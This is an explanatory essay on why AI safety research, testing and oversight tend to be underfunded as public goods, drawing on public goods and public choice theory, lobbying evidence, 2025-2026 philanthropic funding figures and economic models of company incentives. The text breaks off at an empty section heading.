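# Funding AI safety and other public goods when organised interests oppose or neglect them

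## Public goods and the theory of organised interests

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. It includes research into how AI models work and how people can control them, government tests of the most capable models, and inspection of the auditors who check AI companies' claims. Nearly everyone gains a little when this work goes well, while AI regulation and public spending on AI affect a few companies a great deal. Economists and political scientists have studied the same imbalance since the 1950s in fields including national defence, road haulage and medicine. Many of them expect both markets and legislatures to spend too little on goods whose benefits are spread so widely.

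Public goods theory studies why people fail to pay for things that would benefit them all. Governments can make everyone pay through taxes, but they may have little reason to do so. Public choice theory analyses such political decisions by assuming that voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists respond to incentives as people in markets do. Some of the evidence on lobbying fits this theory badly, and how badly matters to anyone who wants to keep public goods funded for more than a year or two.

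### What counts as a public good

A public good has two properties. Nobody can practicably stop people who don't pay from benefiting, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Economists call these properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* says that Paul Samuelson defined the idea by non-rivalry in 1954 and that Richard Musgrave proposed excludability as a criterion five years later. The idea is older, and Samuelson traced his own theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. National defence is the usual example, since an army that protects one resident of a city also protects a neighbour who dodged his taxes, without making the first resident less safe. The definition does not depend on who supplies the good, so a cure published by a private charity is a public good and bread sold by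 a state is not.

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good, and AI safety work includes all of them.

| Kind of good | Can the supplier shut out people who do not pay? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Everyday example | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Food | An hour of a researcher's time, or of a computer's |
| Club good | Yes | No | A film in a cinema | A set of tests that a company licenses to subscribers |
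| Common resource | No | Yes | Fish stocks | Free computing time that any researcher may claim |
| Public good | No | No | National defence | Published research, and tests that anyone may download |

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues similarly observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that computing power, research funding and specialised staff are rivalrous and excludable, while the knowledge that safety research produces often is neither. A published method for reading the internal workings of a model helps every developer that uses it, as well as the people affected by the models. By contrast, a safeguard that helps sell a product is mostly a private good, and an ordinary market will supply it. If a bank pays for a chatbot that does not leak its customers' account details, for example, the bank gets most of the benefit and the vendor gets the bank's money.

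A lot of safety work falls between the bank's chatbot and the published paper. Whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of radio, which was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. Similarly, a developer can patent a safety technique or keep it secret, although Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary. They also point out that some safety work makes models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to withhold it. In a 1955 passage that the advocacy group KEI reprints in *Social Goods*, Samuelson called his public good a "strong polar case" and expected many real government activities to blend the public and the private. The question for any piece of AI safety work is therefore how much of the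 benefit goes to people other than whoever pays for it.

### How much of it to provide

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. With bread, each person buys until another loaf is worth no more to him than it costs. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good at once, so one has to add up what that unit is worth to all of them. Samuelson's condition is that society should go on providing the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (the value to each person of one more unit) equals the marginal cost (the cost of producing that unit):

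MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

*Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by James Buchanan, a founder of public choice theory, explains why the same formula applies to bread. Your loaf is worth nothing to other people, so the sum includes only your own valuation and the rule becomes the ordinary market one.

Suppose that 300 million people each value a programme for testing AI models at 2 dollars a year, and that the programme costs 100 million dollars. Its total benefit is 600 million dollars, six times its cost, although no single person would notice the loss of 2 dollars. Suppose also that each further 100 million dollars of spending adds less benefit than the last, first 1 dollar a person, then 40 cents, then 20 cents. Across the population, these additions are worth 300 million, 120 million and 60 million dollars. The government should therefore spend 300 million dollars in all, because a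 fourth 100 million would add only 60 million in benefits.

Two complications affect the arithmetic. First, Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, stresses that the rule assumes taxes that do not distort people's choices, but real taxes discourage some work and investment. If raising 100 million dollars cost the economy 130 million, the third step in the example would no longer be worth its cost. Second, nobody can observe the 2 dollars. People have a reason to understate what the programme is worth to them if their tax depends on their answer, and no reason to answer carefully if it doesn't. This difficulty is worse for AI safety than for street lighting, because the value of the work depends on how likely one thinks a serious accident is, and informed people's estimates of that differ by large factors.

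### Free riding

People may not pay for a good even when everyone agrees it is worth its cost. One reason is free riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people, Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150, so if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Bob expects Sally to pay, he gains 100 by keeping his money and only 25 by contributing. If he expects her not to pay, he gains nothing by keeping his money and loses 50 by paying for the station alone. Bob therefore keeps his money in either case, Sally reasons the same way, and the station is never funded, even though both wanted it.

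The incentive not to contribute is much stronger with 300 million people. In the example of the testing programme, each of the first 100 million dollars produces 6 dollars of benefit. A citizen who contributes a dollar gets back his share of those 6 dollars, about two millionths of a cent.

People are less selfish than this in practice. John Ledyard surveyed laboratory experiments on public goods in 1995 and found that players typically begin by contributing about half of what would be best for the group, then contribute less as they repeat the game. People will evidently help start a public good out of goodwill, but the experiments give less reason to think that goodwill can sustain it year after year.

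Economists from Adam Smith onwards have concluded that the state should fund public goods through taxation. John Stuart Mill made this case for lighthouses in 1848, arguing that no one could make passing ships pay a toll. Taxation is only one of the options for AI. De Neufville's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises his review with Seth Baum, in which they consider government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities, and conclude that none of them can solve every collective action problem. Private markets do best with club goods, because a supplier can charge for entry. When nobody can be excluded from using a good, the task of providing it falls mainly to government, and somebody then has to persuade the government to pay.

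### Why small groups organise and large ones often do not

That persuasion is itself a public good for everyone who wants the programme. If a campaign succeeds, people who gave nothing to it benefit as much as people who gave a month's salary. The American economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this observation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Until then, scholars had usually assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson's economics dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the counterexample of a farmer whose crop would sell for more under a tariff. If the tariff passes, he gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the farmers' lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide the vote, so he has no selfish reason to pay.

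Olson's condition is short. Let V be the gain to the whole group from some policy, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of winning the policy. The member will act alone only if

F × V > C

that is, only if his share of the group's gain exceeds the whole cost. In a group of ten equal members each gets a tenth of the gain. In a group of a million each gets a millionth.

The 100-million-dollar version of the testing programme is worth 2 dollars to each citizen and costs him 33 cents in tax, so he stands to gain 1.67 dollars. Suppose that one AI company would save 50 million dollars if the legislature blocked the programme, perhaps because the tests delay its products, and that a lobbying campaign costs 6 million. The company keeps the whole saving, so it comes out 44 million ahead if the campaign succeeds. The 300 million citizens could match that campaign by giving 2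 cents each, which none of them would miss. But a citizen who paid for the counter-campaign himself would spend 6 million dollars to gain 1.67, and posting an appeal to each citizen would cost more than the 2 cents it asked for. If the company wins, the citizens lose a net 500 million dollars and the company gains 50 million, which leaves the country 450 million worse off.

Suppose instead that a $6 million campaign would save ten equal companies $5 million each. No company would pay for the campaign alone, but the ten can bargain because each can see what the others do and each one's withdrawal hurts the rest. This kind of bargaining is impossible among a million people, since no one notices whether any one of them takes part. The most capable AI models come from a small number of companies, called frontier developers. By Olson's reasoning, such a small group should have little trouble acting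 together when its members want the same thing.

Olson explained that large groups sometimes organise by using "selective incentives", which reward only individuals who contribute or penalise only those who do not. Labour unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates that farmers receive from affiliated cooperatives and insurers, and medical associations offer journals, certification and insurance. Established and well-paid groups find such incentives more easily than the unemployed or the poor do, and Olson concluded that lobbying as a whole favours people who are already well placed. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, records that scholars came to call Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis". The label is a little unfair, because he excepted small groups and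 groups with some means of coercion or reward. Large citizens' organisations for the environment and consumer protection have existed for decades. Jack Walker found in the early 1980s that many American groups of this kind had started with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or government, which suggests that patrons can provide funding that members will not.

A large member of a group can also provide a public good if it wants the good enough to buy some for itself, which the smaller members then enjoy free. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small and saw it in military alliances, where the largest ally carries a disproportionate share of the cost. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers might pay for AI safety on the same basis. An earlier post by AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett and reached a mixed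 conclusion. It compared the technical problem of building safe AI to asteroid defence, in which one country's best effort is enough for everybody and at least one country probably has reason to make it. It considered holding back from a race harder, because every competitor must show restraint and each has a motive to cheat. The post assumed that governments would lead AI development, but at present it is led by companies, which also have to consider their customers and investors.

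Voters could correct the imbalance at elections if they followed the issue. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that most of them will sensibly choose not to, because learning about a policy takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. He called this rational ignorance. In the example, a citizen who spends an hour reading about the testing programme gives up time worth more than the 1.67 dollars at stake, while the company's lawyers read every draft.

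### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson turned these ideas into a table. He sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated on a small group or diffuse, meaning spread over so many people that each has little reason to fight about them. The examples below are similar to his.

| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
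|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised group resists a policy that helps the public, such as car-safety or pollution law |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: a small group gains at the expense of a public that barely notices, as with farm price supports | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most people gain, as with state pensions |

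AI safety policies can fall into more than one cell of Wilson's typology. A research programme funded from general taxation has diffuse costs and diffuse benefits, so it has few opponents and few determined supporters. A testing programme that can delay a product imposes concentrated costs on developers and provides a diffuse benefit. Wilson recognised that policies of this second kind sometimes pass, and he credited "policy entrepreneurs" such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who use a scandal or disaster to make a neglected cost visible. Wilson's typology is based on the costs and benefits that people perceive, so a good campaign can move a policy from one cell to another. Public attention fades, though, and a programme that depends on appropriations, which legislatures usually grant for one year at a time, needs support again the next year.

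The most influential account of what organised groups want from the state is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry generally gets the regulation it wants and that the rules then work mainly to its advantage. The state can compel people, which no private firm may do, and Stigler listed four uses an industry might have for this power: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers to cash, since new entrants would soon arrive to share a subsidy. Universities, for example, could not keep others from applying for federal research money, so he predicted that the leading ones would end up with a much smaller share.

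A political party wants votes and resources in return. Stigler wrote that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will find all ten working to elect someone else, while the public he protected hardly knows what he did. Elections transmit strong preferences and filter out weak ones, even when a majority holds the weak ones and they add up to more.

Stigler's evidence was stronger for truck regulation than for occupational licensing. He compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Limits were looser where farms owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also studied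 when states began to license 11 occupations, including barbers, lawyers and vets. Only 9 of the 22 relationships he estimated in that study were statistically significant, and he said the results were not robust.

Later writers have associated Stigler with the idea of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in his article. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. A critical essay in ProMarket, published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, puts overclaiming first among the article's faults.

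Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, repaired part of the theory. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, imagined a politician who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n the number who gain from a policy, f the probability that a gainer supports the politician, and h the probability that a loser opposes him. Both probabilities depend on how much each person gains or loses. Adding people to the winning group brings in more potential supporters, but each then gets less and is less likely to support him. The politician shifts money to the favoured group until the support he wins with one more dollar equals the opposition he provokes by taking it.

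Even a dominant industry therefore gets less than it wants. Voters who lose a little will object a little, and careful politicians give those objections some weight because they usually try to serve several groups at once. For a public good, this makes a reduced budget or a weakened mandate more likely than abolition. The testing programme that should have received 300 million dollars might receive 30 million, which is enough for its sponsors to claim success and too little for its opponents to complain about much.

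### How much do lobbies win?

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, argued in 1983 that waste limits what lobbies can take. If a policy costs taxpayers 100 dollars for every 90 that the favoured industry receives, the industry gains almost as much as taxpayers lose. If the industry receives only 20, it has less to fight for, while taxpayers have just as much reason to resist. Becker concluded that competition among pressure groups tends to favour efficient policies, including those that correct market failures. This should help the testing programme, since citizens would lose ten times what the company would gain by blocking it. But in Becker's model the result also depends on how effectively each side turns its stake into pressure. If 300 million people exert almost none, their larger stake may make no difference. Becker's limit is therefore weakest when a large group fails to organise,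 which is the case that worried Olson most.

Peltzman's essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) describes a powerful lobby that eventually lost. In 1970 and 1971 he served on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and worked on a plan to bring competition to trucking and the railways. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. The railways and the businesses that shipped goods stood to gain but did not actively lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, came to the White House and had the plan killed because truckers in nearly every district were frightening his members. In 1975 Ford was president and made the same reform a priority. Within about five years it was law, and the lobby had largely fallen apart. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the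 old system was costing Congress billions of dollars in railway losses. This is roughly what Becker's theory predicts, although the waste had to become very large first.

Peltzman distinguished an industry's influence over whether regulation is created from its influence over what the agency then does, a distinction Stigler had missed. Industries often resist new regulation and lose, as they did with the labour laws of the 1930s and the health and environmental laws of the 1970s, but they take a prominent part in the new agency's work once it exists.

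Evidence on campaign money gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined why campaign spending is so low if money buys policy, a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock had posed decades earlier. Candidates, parties and other organisations spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion that year. Most campaign money came from individuals, in amounts that rose with their income, and the researchers concluded that giving is mainly a form of political participation rather than an investment. About three-quarters of the earlier studies they reviewed found that contributions had either no significant effect on legislators' votes or an effect in the wrong direction.

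These findings are evidence against the crude version of the theory, in which firms buy votes one by one. They are weaker evidence against Stigler's version, in which the threat of backing a rival may influence politicians even if no one spends the money. Recorded votes are also a poor measure of influence over a budget line or a clause that a committee dropped. The study also predates super PACs, which have existed since 2010 and may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. AI companies and their investors have since put money into them.

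*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, took a sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington around 2000, identified the sides on each and followed events for four years. About 60 per cent of the campaigns to change policy failed. Differences in resources accounted for less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich companies often had poor allies and often faced other rich companies. Another, according to the book, is that existing policy already reflects the power of the groups that shaped it, so wealthy interests spend much of their money defending what they have.

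The bias towards existing policy makes a new public goods programme hard to start, because opponents need only prevent action, but it may protect a programme that has survived its first few budgets. The researchers found their 98 issues through working lobbyists, so the sample could not include a public good that nobody lobbied for.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with the opinions of middle-income and affluent Americans and the positions of major interest groups. They found that affluent people and organised groups, especially business groups, had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had almost none when the analysis accounted for the other two. In a 2017 critique, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that majorities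 of both income groups had wanted the same outcome on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method could make average citizens look powerless when they were not.

In the dispute over rich and middle-income voters, the critics are right that the data cannot support a claim that ordinary opinion counts for nothing. But their main objections do little to challenge the finding about interest groups, which is the relevant one for a testing programme or a research budget. Together with the work of Baumgartner and his co-authors, that finding suggests that organised groups matter a good deal, but that the amount each spends on a given fight is a poor predictor of who will win.

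Organised interests sometimes ask for regulation. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why in 1983, using the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly welcomed it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists. In their introduction to the Stigler essays, Lancieri and Zingales mention that Facebook has asked for regulation and that Hewlett-Packard has pressed for stricter environmental rules that would raise its rivals' costs. Even a good safety rule can favour some firms over their competitors. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, large drug companies bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and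 effective far more easily than small ones do, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of the market.

A large AI developer could have the same motive to support compulsory testing, if it can afford the tests and its smaller rivals cannot. Such an ally solves Olson's problem, because it has a large stake and money to spend. It will also want tests that suit its own products, so supporters of the public good may agree with it only that a law is needed.

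### Three routes to underfunding

A public good may be underfunded because nobody pushes for it. Free riding and rational ignorance are enough to cause this, even without opposition. Where this is the cause, funding should be low with no sign of lobbying against it, and it should rise when a frightening event or a determined legislator creates pressure to fund it. Asteroid detection is a fairly clean test, since no industry gains from an asteroid strike.

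In other fields, a group with a concentrated interest of the kind Olson and Stigler described opposes a public good. The group needs only to stop or shrink a programme that most people have never heard of. Cuts should then follow an organised campaign and fall on the work that threatens the group, while related work in the same agency keeps its funding. Research on gun injuries in the United States is the obvious place to look for this pattern.

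Money can also be diverted from its purpose after the legislature has granted it. Officials may spend a tax that voters reserved for one purpose on another that is more popular that year, or the firms that pay for a regulator may bargain over what it does with their fees. Peltzman observed that industries lose the fight over creating an agency and then help to run it. This kind of underfunding is the hardest to detect from outside, because the total budget can hold steady or grow while the part that pays for the original purpose shrinks.

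## Who pays for AI safety research, and how much would be enough

Private donors gave about $540 million for AI safety work in 2025 and expected to give more than three times as much in 2026. Governments also fund some research, and AI companies spend an unknown amount on their own safety teams. Research depends less on politics than testing or inspection does, because a foundation can fund it without winning a vote. But published research is a public good, and Olson's argument gives no reason to expect voluntary funders to pay for enough of it.

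### Where the money comes from

The most complete count of private funding for AI safety is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Public grants from two of its funds (2025) |
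| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Largely other donors' money, given on its advice; the 2026 figure doubles the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess, from $130 million in grants so far and a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement (2026) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of its planned range (2026) |
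| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A programme of academic research (2025); a guess (2026) |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6 million | $30 million | Plans and projections |
| Total | About $540 million | About $1.8 billion | |

These funders sometimes give to one another, so the totals count some money twice. The totals omit two small funds and any grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish. They include training courses, policy work and research on the welfare of AI systems, so technical research gets only part of the money.

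The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest funder to classify. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it promises at least $1 billion over a year, but that money will go to curing diseases, jobs and other programmes as well as AI safety. In September 2026, for example, the foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes as part of its life sciences work. The foundation's programme on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

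Government research grants appear to be much smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic, Amazon and Schmidt Sciences were among the contributors, so some of this money is private. No reliable world total for government grants seems to exist. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, March 2025) allowed $100 million a year for all the national AI safety institutes, which test models as well as doing research.

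Fox's generous upper bound for total spending by companies, governments, universities and charities was $400 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million from philanthropists alone. Fox counted research on controlling powerful AI, while Coefficient Giving counted a wider field, and there is no agreed definition that would reconcile the two figures.

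Company spending is the largest unknown, partly because much of it is hard to classify. Training a model to refuse requests for dangerous chemical recipes, for example, is both safety work and part of finishing a product. Public commitments are also an unreliable guide to what companies spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superhuman AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*), but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Investors have also put $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Counting that as safety money would more than quadruple the total for 2026, but the company also intends to build extremely capable AI.

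### Why the ratio to industry investment proves little

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about 400 times what private donors expected to spend on AI safety. Campaigners often use such comparisons, which show that the industry could afford more research but not that the research would be worth its cost.

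The $725 billion pays for buildings, chips and power supplies, many of which will serve paying customers. Safety research mainly requires skilled people's time and some computing power, so it might need far less money even if it were equally important. Airlines spend much more on aircraft than governments spend on investigating crashes, but that doesn't show that there are too few investigators. The gap between the $725 billion and safety funding would also grow if Amazon built another data centre for online shopping, although the value of safety research would stay the same. The donors' total also excludes the safety work that companies fund themselves.

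Under Samuelson's rule, research funding should grow as long as the next dollar would bring more than a dollar of benefit to everyone combined. Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants made by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. This suggests that good projects are going without funds, but it is a fundraiser's estimate of its own recommendations. Part of the gap also arises because Good Ventures declines some grants or is the wrong donor for them, and more varied donors could close that part without more money in total.

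### What the reduction in risk might be worth

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much spending the danger would justify. He considered both the risk that someone uses AI to make something like a lethal virus and the risk that an AI system itself destroys humanity. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think that the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

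American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 per cent of GDP. But if the best available programme removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth $1,000 a year per person.

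Jones's model balances what people give up today against their chance of surviving to enjoy later years. Each extra dollar of spending on safety reduces the risk by less than the one before, and each dollar taken from consumption hurts more than the one before. Spending should therefore rise until

(reduction in everyone's probability of death from one more dollar) × (value of all the lives at stake) = one dollar

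This is Samuelson's condition again, with the benefit measured in survival.

Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even if people placed no value on future generations. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion, more than 160 times what private donors expected to give worldwide in 2026. The best level of spending depends heavily on the assumptions. In one scenario, AI threatens to kill everyone within ten years and spending can halve the risk. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a Klement on Investing blog post about the paper, reports that the best level is then about four times the US defence budget. If the initial risk is half as large, it falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If spending can remove only 20 per cent of the risk, it is 5.9 per cent, and if people also care about their descendants, it is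 29.5 per cent.

Some of these figures may be too high, because the $10 million value of a life comes from decisions about small risks, and people's willingness to pay for safety may not keep rising in proportion when the sums exceed their annual income. The Covid comparison shows what a country once did, but not whether it was wise. Jones also counts more than research as "spending". A year's delay in releasing a dangerous model would count, as closed restaurants did in 2020, so his 1 per cent is not a target for research budgets.

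The case for spending on research depends most on his assumptions about how large the risk is and how much of it the spending can remove. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the $1.8 billion of private money expected in 2026 is worth spending if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by one in 1.9 million. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next decade, or about one in 1,000 each year, spending $300 billion a year would have to remove about 9 per cent of the annual risk to be worthwhile. If the danger were ten times smaller, it would have to remove nearly 90 per cent, which is hard to believe. But even at that lower risk, spending $18 billion, ten times the current private total, would have to remove only about 5 per cent.

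Current spending therefore looks too low under a wide range of beliefs about the danger, provided that additional money reduces the danger at all. No experiment has measured how much risk a safety grant removes, and none could easily detect a change of one in 1.9 million. According to DT Next, Jones admitted that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". His calculation gives a strong reason to look for good ways to spend much more, but it doesn't show whether such ways exist.

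### What companies have reason to pay for

Donors and governments would need to pay for less safety research if companies already had good reason to make their models safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the main reasons to doubt that they do. A company ordinarily invests in safety because unsafe products lose customers, damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits or regulation. Those pressures are weaker when buyers cannot judge the product. Airline passengers cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane, and most users of an AI model know just as little about how it will behave. The pressures are also weaker when a failure harms outsiders. A car with bad brakes can kill a pedestrian who had no part in choosing it, and the manufacturer has less financial reason to prevent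 that death unless the law makes it pay.

Competition makes both problems worse if the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage. Each developer might prefer that all of them spend another six months testing, but fear losing the market if it waits alone. Askell and her colleagues called this a collective action problem. They thought developers were more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, share the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, risk little if a rival cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. They also acknowledged that the first company into a market often does worse than those that follow, and when that happens developers have less reason to cut corners.

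Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, recently built a model of the ordinary commercial part of the problem. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. Travel agencies, for instance, might use it to answer customers, and a chatbot that gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over an access fee, after which each agency can pay for further training of its own and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

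cost = a + b / nᵝ

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the initial cost of accidents, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces them. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The provider spends too little by the same measure. If its safety work is worth $1 million to each of ten agencies, and bargaining gives it half of that value in higher fees, it earns $5 million from work worth $10 million. It will therefore turn the work down if it costs between $5 million and $10 million, even though the industry as a whole would profit. Tsoy found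 that minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers only modest errors that more training data can reduce. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and it also leaves out harm to bystanders who can't damage a firm's reputation or get it penalised. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm to those bystanders, so the underinvestment is probably worse for the dangers that concern Jones than for a misleading chatbot.

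A developer that wants more safety research must take the resources from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a lab that initially uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for services to customers. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI during an 18-month period of rapid progress, without making customers much worse off. It can take extra computing power for safety from customer services or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models and delays when the computers used for capability research become available to serve customers.

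The less harmful choice depends on what happens to those computers after the period of rapid progress. If customers would then receive more than about 63.5 per cent of all computing power, delay harms them enough that the regulator should take the extra computing power from customer services. If they would receive less, the regulator should take it from capability research. The threshold rises if the regulator is willing to sacrifice more customer service, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. Cutting capability research also does less harm when it starts with a larger share of the computers, and it becomes the better choice when that share exceeds about 64 per cent. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concluded from these figures that the computing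 power for extra safety work should come from capability research, even if customers could later use every computer that research released.

In Gan's main scenario, taking the computing power from customers and using more of it early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Early research helps most because it makes every later stage safer. Gan says these figures come from a scenario built on people's judgements about risk. They depend on the assumption that safety research works, so they are not evidence that it does. The condition for choosing between the two budgets is more useful, although a regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research to apply it.

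### Is money what the field lacks?

The two kinds of research are hard to separate because safety work often makes a product better. For example, human feedback that makes a model less offensive also makes it more useful. Companies will fund this work without a grant. A donor who pays for it may only save them money, and could increase the danger if the work speeds up the development of more capable models. This is a good argument against funding work just because it is labelled safety. It applies much less to work that no customer would buy, such as methods for detecting whether a model is deliberately deceiving its testers, or independent investigations that might embarrass a developer.

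People in the field also report a shortage of staff and projects. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. A new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* began a public search for people to start new organisations.

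A commenter on the May post was not convinced. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and he pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars after a month or two of work by temporary staff. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that such organisations might want money from other donors, might have uses for it that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, or might be waiting for review. He added that starting a new organisation takes far more staff time than answering an application.

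Both may be right. A field that triples its income in a year will have trouble spending it well, and an extra billion dollars in 2026 might have done little good. Over five years, though, funders can train researchers, pay experienced people to change careers and hire more grantmakers. The shortage of researchers and grantmakers therefore limits how quickly spending should rise more than how high it should eventually go. The shortage also seems to result partly from having one dominant funder, since an organisation waiting for Coefficient Giving has few other places to apply.

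### Dependence on a few donors

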